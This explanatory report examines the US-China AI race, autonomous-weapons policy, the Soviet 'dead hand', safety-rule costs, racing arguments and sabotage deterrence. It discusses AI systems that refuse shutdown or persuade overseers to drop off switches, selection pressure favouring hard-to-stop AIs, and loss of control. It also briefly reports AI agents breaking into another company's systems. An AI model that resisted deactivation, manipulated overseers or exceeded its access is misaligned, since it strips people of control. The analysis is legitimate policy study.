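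The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 normally requires a senior review for autonomous weapons. The 2023 text exempts weapons that defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels", provided that an operator can intervene and stop them and that they select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment.

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that this exemption was new. Putting a supervised autonomous weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vehicle used to need senior approval. He also points out that the new text is, oddly, looser for uncrewed ships than for crewed ones. Autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships are exempt from the review only if they are for local defence against sudden or massed attacks, but the exemption for uncrewed ships has no such limit.

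The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop armed robots. Such weapons must still pass tests and a legal review, and officials must record why they qualify for the exemption. The rules of engagement determine when a weapon may fire. But limiting targets to equipment doesn't fully protect people, because a small boat counts as equipment even when it is full of sailors.

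Supervision is also weaker when the supervisor is far away. Scharre explains that the old exemption for weapons defending a base applied only if the weapon was at the base, where people could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text dropped that condition. On an uncrewed ship, people have to shut the weapon down over a communications link, which an enemy can jam.

The directive gives no reason for the exemption and does not mention China. The exemption is good evidence that the Pentagon wants machines to be able to defend themselves. It is little evidence that the AI race is the cause, because a navy that planned to use uncrewed ships would want to defend them against any enemy.

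### When communications fail

Every uncrewed system needs a plan for losing contact with its operator. It could return home, wait, finish its task or start choosing targets by itself. A state may want a drone that accepts as few outside signals as possible, since an enemy could use them to take control of it. In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 spy drone and claimed to have taken control of it electronically, although American officials blamed a malfunction.

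Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive required engineers to design those on uncrewed platforms so that they would not start choosing their own targets if they lost contact. The 2023 version has no such rule. However, a weapon designed to choose targets after losing contact would still need the senior review, unless an exemption applies, because it has an autonomous mode.

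The most extreme known plan for lost communications is Perimeter, a Soviet system often called "Dead Hand". *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes it as a way to prevent a sudden nuclear strike from paralysing the Soviet arsenal. Without such a system, an enemy might have disabled thousands of weapons by killing a few leaders. American intelligence saw a test on 13 November 1984, when it tracked two long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart.

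Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, dates the system's entry into service to 1985. Its operation would have gone roughly as follows:

1. Sensors detect shaking, light and air pressure that indicate a nuclear attack.
2. If the attack has destroyed the leadership, Perimeter receives an order to fire its command missiles.
3. The command missiles climb about 30 miles and broadcast launch codes.
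4. The surviving nuclear missiles launch, even if the crews at their silos are dead.

The dispute is mainly about who or what gives the order in the second step. Blair wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads "automatically" if the top commanders were dead or out of action. Beudot describes three duty officers with "the fate of humanity in their hands". The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* says few details are public, but finds Perimeter very similar to an American system of emergency rockets that needed a human decision. Both descriptions could be partly right, since the final launches might have been automatic even if officers had to release the command missiles.

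Perimeter may also have made Soviet leaders less hasty. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a hobbyist wiki, attributes this claim to one of the system's developers, Yarynich. A leader who received an unconfirmed warning could wait, because retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and he died. The wiki is a weak source, but it makes sense that a state whose weapons can survive a surprise attack has less reason to use them at the first alarm.

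Perimeter is strong evidence that fear of a rival can lead a state to make its weapons less dependent on orders from its leaders. However, it was not a modern AI system, and it protected the machinery only to preserve the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. If the three officers in the bunker had the final say, Perimeter also transferred human control to them rather than removing it.

### Cyber defence without waiting for people

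An attack on a computer network can spread before anyone reads the first warning. Security software therefore blocks suspicious traffic and isolates infected machines automatically. Some of it also protects itself. Attackers often try to disable antivirus programs first, so makers design the programs so that only an authorised administrator can switch them off.

More ambitious versions have been tested. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which seven computer systems, without human help, repaired flaws in their own software and attacked one another's.

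Striking back automatically is much riskier than blocking an attack. Attackers often work through computers they have hijacked, so a counterattack could shut down a hospital's network instead of the enemy's. Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, claimed in 2014 that the National Security Agency was developing a program that could retaliate without human involvement, but the agency has not publicly confirmed this. Directive 3000.09 would not cover such a program because it excludes cyber weapons. Other rules might cover it, and some of those could be secret.

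There is good evidence that states defend their networks automatically, but little public evidence about how far they let software act outside their own networks.

### An AI system that may refuse to stop

A government might let a general AI system protect itself, as antivirus software does. If an AI system ran much of a country's cyber defence, an enemy with a stolen password could switch it off a few minutes before an attack, or retrain it to ignore the attack. To prevent this, officials might let the system refuse suspicious orders to shut down or change. Developers already train AI models to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages. But the system would have to decide which orders are suspicious, and it could refuse a legitimate one by mistake.

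Published American policy does not allow AI weapons to protect themselves against deactivation. The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020 and included in its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, require "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". President Trump's June 2026 memorandum also required military AI to be controllable.

The memorandum's ban on off switches held by companies does not change this, because it leaves the government's own switch in place.

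China's published position is vaguer because it defines unacceptable weapons narrowly, and a weapon may not meet that definition just because nobody can stop it.

A government that let an AI system resist its operators would have good reason to keep this secret, so the lack of public evidence does not prove that neither country has done it. Still, the claim that the rivalry has already led either government to do so needs better evidence than general statements about speed or autonomy.

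### Does competition favour systems that are hard to stop?

AI systems might become hard to stop without any government deciding that they should. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition could have this effect in much the same way as evolution shapes living things. Natural selection needs only three conditions:

- individuals differ from one another
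- later versions resemble earlier ones
- some versions spread more than others.

AI systems meet all three, since they vary, developers build new ones from old ones, and users copy the ones that work.

Hendrycks compares an AI system that is easy to deactivate with one so tightly integrated into daily operations that removing it would cause trouble. People are more likely to deactivate the first, so the second is more likely to survive and influence later systems, even if it has no wish to survive.

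A hypothetical example shows how quickly AI systems that are hard to switch off could spread. Suppose half of an army's systems are easy to switch off and half are hard. Each year the army retires 30% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and replaces them with copies of the systems that remain. The hard ones then make up 56% of the total after one year, 78% after five and 93% after ten.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, expresses this mathematically. In its simplest form, a trait's average changes by Cov(w, z)/w̄ each generation. Here z is 1 for a system that is hard to stop and 0 for one that is easy to stop, w is its chance of surviving the year, and w̄ is the average chance. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how strongly survival is associated with being hard to stop. In the first year, the covariance is 0.05 and the average chance of survival is 0.8, so the share of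 hard-to-stop systems rises by 0.05/0.8, or about 6 percentage points.

In Hendrycks's account, competition pushes companies and countries to hand more decisions to AI systems, because those that refuse fall behind. People check a system's work carefully at first, then drop the checks after months without an error. A system that tends to preserve itself might also persuade its overseers that an easily accessible off switch is "a needless liability".

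Rivalry between states would make the argument for removing an AI system's off switch harder to dismiss, because a switch that an enemy can reach is a liability. An official might be unable to tell whether the system's advice to remove the switch was sound or came from its tendency to preserve itself.

The economist Tyler Cowen responded in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that such extreme conclusions needed a formal model, which biologists and economists know how to build. His criticism is fair, since the army in the example ends up with hard-to-stop systems only because of the assumed retirement rates, and Hendrycks does not estimate the real ones.

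In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet the three conditions, but argue that the result depends on who does the selecting. Dog breeders choose which animals reproduce, and they have produced gentle, obedient dogs. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, they can favour obedience too. In the example, if the army inspected its systems and each year retired 40% of those that were hard to switch off instead of 10%, the share that was easy to switch off would rise from 50% to 68% in five years.

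Competition can make a technology safer. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced standards and accidents ruined reputations. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its makers understand it less well.

The comparison with dog breeding is less reassuring for armies than for airlines. As Boudry and Friederich note, some breeders select dogs for aggression, and a military might likewise select AI systems for lethality. A military also has reason to choose systems that keep working when an enemy tries to stop them. If it tested them against enemy interference but seldom checked whether its own staff could still switch them off, it could end up with systems that resisted both the enemy and its own staff.

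Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems began copying themselves and competing without human supervision, the systems that survived might aggressively resist shutdown. They leave aside the separate argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid shutdown. So an AI system might resist its owner even if Hendrycks is wrong about natural selection.

### Obeying the owner and nobody else

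An AI system that protects itself would be safest if it resisted outsiders but still obeyed authorised people. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires both protection against tampering and procedures for switching weapons off. Before a weapon enters service, tests must also show that people can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't behave as intended. That ability needs protection too, because an enemy would want to use it.

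A system can check a digital signature, which shows that an order came from someone who holds a secret key. Relying on one key is risky because an enemy might steal it or its holder might be unreachable in a crisis. Suppose each key has a 10% chance of being stolen and each holder is unreachable 20% of the time. The table compares a system that needs one particular official's key with one that needs keys from any three of five officials.

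| Keys needed to stop the system | Chance that an enemy can forge the order | Chance that the owner cannot give it |
|---|---|---|
| One particular key | 10% | 20% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Sharing the keys helps against both dangers in this example. But the calculation assumes that thefts and absences are independent, and one strike on a capital city could kill all five officials.

Signatures do not help if the enemy jams the link and no order arrives. A state could prepare for this by making the system's permission to operate expire. If a patrol boat needed a new signed permission every six hours, jamming could still stop it, but not immediately. The owner would also know that a boat that lost contact would stop within six hours, if the timer worked.

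How hard it should be to stop an AI system depends on what the system does. A forged order to stop a drone that photographs the coast would do little harm, so almost any of its operators could have the power to stop it. A forged order to stop a system that shoots down incoming missiles could be disastrous, so a state might reasonably demand more proof that an order is genuine.

A digital signature cannot establish who ought to have the keys. On 18 August 1991, plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev cut off communications at the Soviet leader's holiday home in Crimea, including those of the three officers who guarded his nuclear briefcase. He instantly lost all power to launch a nuclear strike, according to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*. A machine that only checks keys would obey plotters who had stolen them. A state could instead let an AI system judge who its lawful leaders were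 and refuse orders from usurpers, but the system could then mistake a lawful president for a usurper and refuse his orders too.

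## How much would restraint cost, and would winning be worth the risk?

The AI safety rules that American lawmakers have proposed would probably shorten the United States' lead over China by days or weeks. A year-long pause that China did not join would eliminate the lead. Whether winning a race to superintelligence would be worth the danger depends largely on whether a short lead could bring lasting dominance and whether China will race regardless of what the United States does.

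### What the proposed rules would cost

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost in late 2025. He looked at California's and New York's rules for large AI developers and at a proposed federal bill. Broadly, they ask companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help to cause mass deaths, and tell the government if they could. His calculation has five steps:

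1. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run similar tests, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company pays higher salaries, so he allows it $25 million.
2. He expected the training of GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth.
3. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay. They suggested a figure ten times as high, or about 1%.
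4. The next round of rules might require outside audits and chips that report their location. He guesses that these would add another 1%.
5. The United States had about ten times as much computing power as China. If training cost 2% more, it could train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of 10 times.

Alexander treats the tenfold advantage as a lead of one to two years. If every tenfold increase in computing power is worth the same amount of time, a 2% rise in costs uses up about 0.9% of that lead (log₁₀ 1.02 ≈ 0.009), or three to six days.

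The lead he assumed now looks too long, because most tests of actual models put China four to nine months behind. But 0.9% of a shorter lead is also less time, under two days if the lead is six months. A two-week halt, by contrast, uses up two weeks of the lead however long it is. The table shows how much of its lead the United States would use up if it acted alone and China kept up its pace.

| What the United States does alone | Share of an 18-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead |
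|---|---|---|
| Pays 2% more for training | 1% | 1% |
| Pays twice as much for training | 30% | 30% |
| Stops development for two weeks | 3% | 8% |
| Stops development for three months | 17% | 50% |
| Stops development for a year | 67% | All of it, and China moves six months ahead |

The figures for training costs assume that the United States still has ten times as much computing power as China. If chip sales to China cut that to twice as much, a 2% rise in training costs would use up about 3% of the U.S. lead.

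Alexander also considers what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and ten such burdens arrived together. They would double the cost of training, a serious loss. So many modest rules together might decide the race, although any single one is very unlikely to.

### Is the real cost hidden?

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on another blog, argues that Alexander counts the wrong thing. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but the reply claims that the department slows the business by much more than that. Rules also tend to multiply, and the young researchers whom AI companies want to hire may dislike compliance work.

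This objection is reasonable, but Alexander's 1% already includes a tenfold allowance for friction, and the reply doesn't measure how much Facebook's lawyers slow the company down. The two writers also agree more than they seem to, since both have doubts about laws like Colorado's, which regulates the schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions. Alexander thinks such a law could do more damage than any test of a new model, because it discourages the everyday use of AI, which is where China is strongest.

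They draw opposite lessons from the attacks of 11 September 2001. The reply cites aviation security as a set of rules that kept growing. Alexander cites it as an example of governments overreacting to a disaster, and argues that a light rule that prevented an AI disaster might also prevent a very burdensome rule. Events in 2026 give him some support. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, longer than the delay he would expect from two rounds of safety rules. But nobody knows whether those rules would have prevented the break-in.

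### Security and long pauses

Some precautions could protect the lead rather than shrink it. California's law requires large developers to report how they guard the *weights* of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run it. Chips that report their location would help the government catch smugglers. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objects that better security widens the lead only if Chinese progress depends on theft, and its author saw little sign of that. American agencies have since accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, but distillation can work through ordinary customer access, so guarding the weights would not stop it.

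Good security is also hard to achieve. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would hold off a determined attack by a major state. They put AI companies at about level two or three, and think a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to get them to level four or five.

A long pause would cost far more than tests or security. Few people want the United States to pause alone. Even Pause AI, which Alexander calls the most extreme organisation in the debate, mainly asks for a treaty that China would also sign. A joint pause would freeze the gap between the two countries' models, but China could keep improving its chips and would be better placed when the treaty ended. Alexander thinks a fair treaty would have to restrict Chinese chipmaking, compensate the United States in some other way, or be delayed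 five to ten years until China had caught up in chips.

He expects China to become a serious competitor in computing power by about 2035, and probably to lead after that. If he is right, the United States would lose little from a joint pause of a few months, but could lose its main advantage during a pause of ten years.

### Racing in order to slow down later

People who want to race often accept that superintelligence is dangerous. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, argues that the free world must win the race to AGI and also avert the threats to human survival that any winner would still face. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, goes further and treats the danger as a reason to hurry. He set out his case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, and Rendall and colleagues describe how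 he connects it to safety:

1. Superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive economic and military advantage.
2. China can still compete, so an American victory is not certain.
3. An authoritarian winner could use superintelligence to coerce and manipulate people so effectively that its rule might never end.
4. A country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it, by slowing down at the most dangerous moment to work on alignment.
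5. From that position of strength, Washington could oversee an international safety regime.

The fourth step depends on the size of the lead. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, and a lead of one or two months would be much more dangerous. The measured gap is between the two.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they describe further arguments for it. AI that cured diseases sooner would save lives. Safety researchers also need powerful models to study, and may one day use them as assistants, so slowing the best models could slow safety research too. If so, a year's delay would add less than a year's worth of progress on safety.

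In October 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a similar strategy for a group of countries. A coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". According to *counter considerations on ai arms races*, it would also share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. By September 2026 he was asking companies to slow down and give up some of the lead over China, but only as much as would still keep democracies ahead.

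Others do not want to give up any of the US lead. Waller, in *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*, writes that the United States "can afford no peer competitor in AI". On this view, there is never a good time to slow down, because every pause brings a peer closer. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* (2026) describes a debate between Harvard students on the question. One team argued that falling behind in technology was the most dangerous risk, and that an imperfect strategy now was better than a perfect one later. The other team replied that speed alone does not make a country secure, and that better models also make it easier to launch cyberattacks and build biological weapons.

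Aschenbrenner's plan therefore needs a government that would slow down once it was ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, and Trump's refusal to slow down in September 2026, when he believed the United States was leading, supports their doubt. A president who took the danger more seriously might act differently.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions that they think the case for racing needs, and argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed rival. The second is that governments are rational, care most about their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do.

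The first danger is war. A rational Chinese government that saw the United States approaching a decisive advantage would regard this as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the work was complete. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such an attack:

- China does not understand what superintelligence means. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
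- The United States keeps the project secret. This would be hard, because so large a project needs enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity.
- China expects to win. But then the race is very close, and neither side has a lead to spend on safety.

Espionage makes this worse for the United States. If Chinese spies can steal the technology, the American lead disappears, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

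The conditions that would give one country a decisive advantage would also make losing control of AI more likely. Rivals could keep up if AI improved gradually, so winning outright requires a very fast jump in ability. That would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control. And a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be a mortal threat to its own makers if it escaped their control.

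The last danger Katzke and Futerman describe is that the race could destroy American democracy even if the United States won. The few people who controlled the superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, and could use it to seize power. A government that built the system quickly and in secret would also have had little chance to set up checks on those people.

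A numerical example in the paper shows why a state might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States holds back. If the United States considers every result of China building it as bad as losing control, it will build. But the example leaves out war and a seizure of power at home. If building also carried a 10% risk of each, and the three risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, and holding back would be safer. The two options are equally risky when each of the three risks is about 7%.

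Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer to hold back if they expected the other to do so. In their illustration, a state gets 10 points if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even weak trust would be enough. In the earlier stag hunt with a 20% risk of catastrophe, the threshold was 44%. The thresholds differ because the two examples use different values for how much better mutual restraint is than a race, which nobody has measured.

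The argument works well against Aschenbrenner, who accepts its main assumption. It is much weaker against a government that wants better AI for its economy and army but does not expect any single invention to settle the contest. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this, since they think the United States can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

### More dangers and a smaller prize

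Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that racing is against a country's own interests, but much of their case does not require a decisive advantage. They list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe:

1. An AI system with the wrong goals takes power from people.
2. Someone uses an obedient AI system to take power.
3. A country starts a war to stop its rival from building AGI first.
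4. AI causes one upheaval after another until society can no longer cope.
5. People hand decisions to AI systems bit by bit until they can no longer take them back.

Better alignment would deal directly with only the first. The others also need laws, treaties and new institutions, which a government cannot speed up as easily as it can build data centres. This weakens Aschenbrenner's plan, because a few months of technical work at the end of a race would leave most of the list unaddressed.

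Racing would also make the technical work harder. If AI progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as much time to learn from each generation of models before the next one arrives. Much of their work consists of tests that show when a model is too dangerous to use, and a developer that is unwilling to stop gains little from such tests.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would gain as much as supporters of racing expect. If AI progress were divided into numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. To gain a decisive advantage, a country would have to get far ahead and stay there while the rival stole its models, copied their answers and perhaps sabotaged its data centres. An intelligence explosion could open a large gap quickly, but would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the leading system.

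Rendall and colleagues reduce the dangers of a race to three: being overtaken, war and loss of control. Their discussion of war is more cautious than Katzke and Futerman's. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over computer research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take a similar risk if it saw its rival's AI improving explosively.

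On loss of control, a 2023 survey found that 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. The number of developers is also a concern. A 2020 study counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and the least careful one may decide what happens to everyone. If ten developers each built the same dangerous system, and each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would release it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neither American restraint alone nor an American victory that left the other developers at work would remove this danger.

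In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Dung worked on three of these papers and Hellrigel-Holderbaum on two, so the papers' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy would be worse than risking nuclear war. They warn that officials in an AI race might reason the same way and, in a line quoted by Rendall and colleagues, "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if they could not bear to fall behind. This is a prediction, not evidence that any official has made such a choice. It is plausible, though, because the accepted-risk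 formula gave 24% for a government that thought losing was only half as bad as a catastrophe.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a deterrent called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each great power would threaten to wreck any rival project that came close to superintelligence. It would start with secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and strike data centres only as a last resort. If every government expected its own project to be sabotaged, none would have much reason to try to build superintelligence.

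The plan depends on how well the sabotage works. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of producing superintelligence if nobody interferes. If a rival has a 90% chance of stopping it, the chance of success falls to 5%, and the project is hardly worth starting. If better security cuts the rival's chance to 30%, the project's chance of success is 35%, and a government might well go ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise several objections:

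- Sabotage may stop working. Cyberattacks have seldom done severe, targeted damage, even in wars between countries that are good at them, and AI could help developers repair weaknesses in their systems. The only remaining threat would then be missiles.
- Missiles could start a nuclear war by mistake. A government might strike a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous system there.
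- Every government must already believe in the doctrine. A leader who does not expect an attack will not hold back for fear of one.
- The effect is temporary. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let a country make progress without huge data centres, which are the easiest targets.
- Governments would want AI systems that were good at outwitting and restraining a powerful enemy, and such systems might be more inclined to seek power for themselves.

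They do not reject deterrence, because a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and even a temporary delay would give safety research more time. They leave open whether deterrence or a race would be more dangerous.

MAIM and the Manhattan trap both depend on whether states would attack each other's AI projects. If they would, racing is very dangerous, but the threat of attack may also deter it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would attack. If they are right, a race is less likely to end in war, but a threat of sabotage is also less likely to prevent the race. A critic of racing therefore cannot easily argue both that a race would probably lead to an attack and that nobody would believe a threat to attack.

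### Where the two sides part

Neither side relies much on the claim that superintelligence is impossible or far away. They disagree more about whether a lead of a few months could become permanent power. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* says neither country is likely to gain a lead large enough to spread its values around the world unchallenged for long. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander points out that Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country now has electric power. He applies this only to AI that turns out to be an ordinary technology, which superintelligence might not be.

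Even a sudden jump in AI capability might not give a country a lasting lead. One reader of *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* observed that a country whose AI was a million times better might still be only a few months ahead. If its rival's AI started improving itself later but improved faster, the rival could overtake it. The reader accepted that the leading country might prevent this, for instance by buying up all the chips.

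The two sides also disagree about how bad losing would be. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that if AI stays fairly ordinary, a defeated United States would end up like Europe, which is "not that bad", but that if AI becomes godlike, the loss would be permanent. Aschenbrenner fears an endless dictatorship, a prospect that would make a high risk of catastrophe easier to accept. *The Manhattan Trap* recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when scientists discussed whether the first atomic test could set fire to the atmosphere. He said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

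The disagreement about China's response is at least partly about facts. After lowering the value of a race to allow for its dangers and doubtful prize, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a state 3 points if both sides hold back or if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes. Even with this ranking, if the rival's choice is fixed, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better whenever the rival races.

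Their case therefore depends on American restraint making Chinese restraint more likely. Suppose there is a 70% chance that China would hold back if the United States did, but only a 10% chance if the United States raced. Restraint would then be worth 2.1 points and racing 1.2. If the chance were 70% either way, restraint would still be worth 2.1 but racing would be worth 2.4, and the supporters of racing would be right.

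China's behaviour so far supports arguments both for and against restraint. Its government has not obviously joined a race to superintelligence, which suggests that its choice is still open. But *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* points out that it can also move money very quickly towards a goal it considers strategic. If American officials held back because China was holding back, they would have to keep checking that it still was.

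## What would make restraint cheaper while the rivalry lasts?

Each country would lose less by holding back if it could see that its rival was holding back too, if safety work took less time, or if the precautions were worth taking whatever the rival did. The United States and China have made several commitments on AI since 2024, but none limits how fast either country may develop AI, and most would be hard to check. So far the two governments have mainly agreed to talk, which could help if they use the talks to learn about each other's precautions.

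### Three ways to lower the cost

In the opening case, a government considers a three-month test while its rival is three months behind. The test would use up the whole lead if the rival kept working, but none of it if the rival ran an equally long test. The expected loss of lead is therefore the length of the delay multiplied by the chance that the rival keeps working.

| Length of the test | 80% chance that the rival keeps going | 20% chance that the rival keeps going |
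|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 72 days lost | 18 days lost |
| 14 days | 11 days lost | 3 days lost |

Assurance about the rival alone cuts the government's expected loss from 72 days to 18, and a faster test alone cuts it to 11. Together, they cut it to 3 days.

Evaluators can reduce the delay to a model's release without shortening their tests by starting during training. If they start 11 weeks before the model is finished, a 13-week test delays its release by only two weeks. The outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit could work this way. But an unfinished model keeps changing, so evaluators would have only the last two weeks to test an ability that appears late in training.

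Some precautions are worth taking even if the rival takes none. Suppose a two-week test has a 25% chance of preventing an accident that would halt a company's work for 60 days. The test prevents 15 days of delay on average and causes at most 14, so the company gains from it without any promise from China. Protecting a model from thieves and checking that its off switch works can also save more time than they take.

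Making safety easier to achieve can still backfire if it tempts a state to use a system that remains dangerous, as in Stafford and colleagues' model. Fast tests therefore help most when a bad result can stop a release.

### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) that this sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and to agree, China also had to depart from the position of its partner Russia, which had opposed similar wording in international bodies.

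The next agreements came under President Trump. After he met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*). In late September, after Xi visited Washington, the administration announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026) and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's account of the September talks mentioned continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

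The US administration sought to limit the scope of its dialogue with China. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of this diplomacy, set out more practical aims on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control.

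Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. None of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention military decisions. China's embassy in Washington used almost the same words as Xi, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*.

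Bessent may have been right despite China's silence, because Xi may have agreed in conversation to something that his officials were not ready to publish. But a single sentence about nuclear weapons took over a year to negotiate, so the two leaders are unlikely to have settled the details of a much wider promise in one afternoon.

Trump added his own promise on 20 November, saying that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference he repeated that whoever wins the race wins, as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports. The rivalry had not eased either, as his Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips three days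 before the summit. KJZZ links the new tone to a growing number of technology outages at home, which had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director.

By 28 November, neither government had explained how it would monitor the military agreement or which actions counted as major (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump and Xi were expected to hold their fourth meeting that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

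### How much the commitments restrain

A commitment does the most to make restraint easier when it forbids something a state might want to do, the other side could see a breach, and it gives both sides less reason to move first.

| Commitment | What it forbids | Could the other side see a breach? | Effect on the reason to move first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | Hardly, because launch systems are secret | Small, and only if each side believes the other |
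| AI dialogue, 2026 | Nothing | It could see the other side stop attending | Depends on what the two sides learn |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Nothing that either side has announced | Sometimes, if the victim traces an incident by itself | Could be large in a crisis |
| Human involvement in military decisions, 2026 | Unclear | Hardly, because it can depend on a software setting | Very small without checks |
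| Joint guardrails, promised in 2026 | Nothing yet | Nothing to breach yet | None yet |

The nuclear statement still allows AI to interpret radar signals, estimate the enemy's intentions and recommend a launch. A president with ten minutes to decide would formally keep control but depend almost completely on the machine's summary. The statement does rule out an AI version of the Soviet "dead hand" in its most automatic form.

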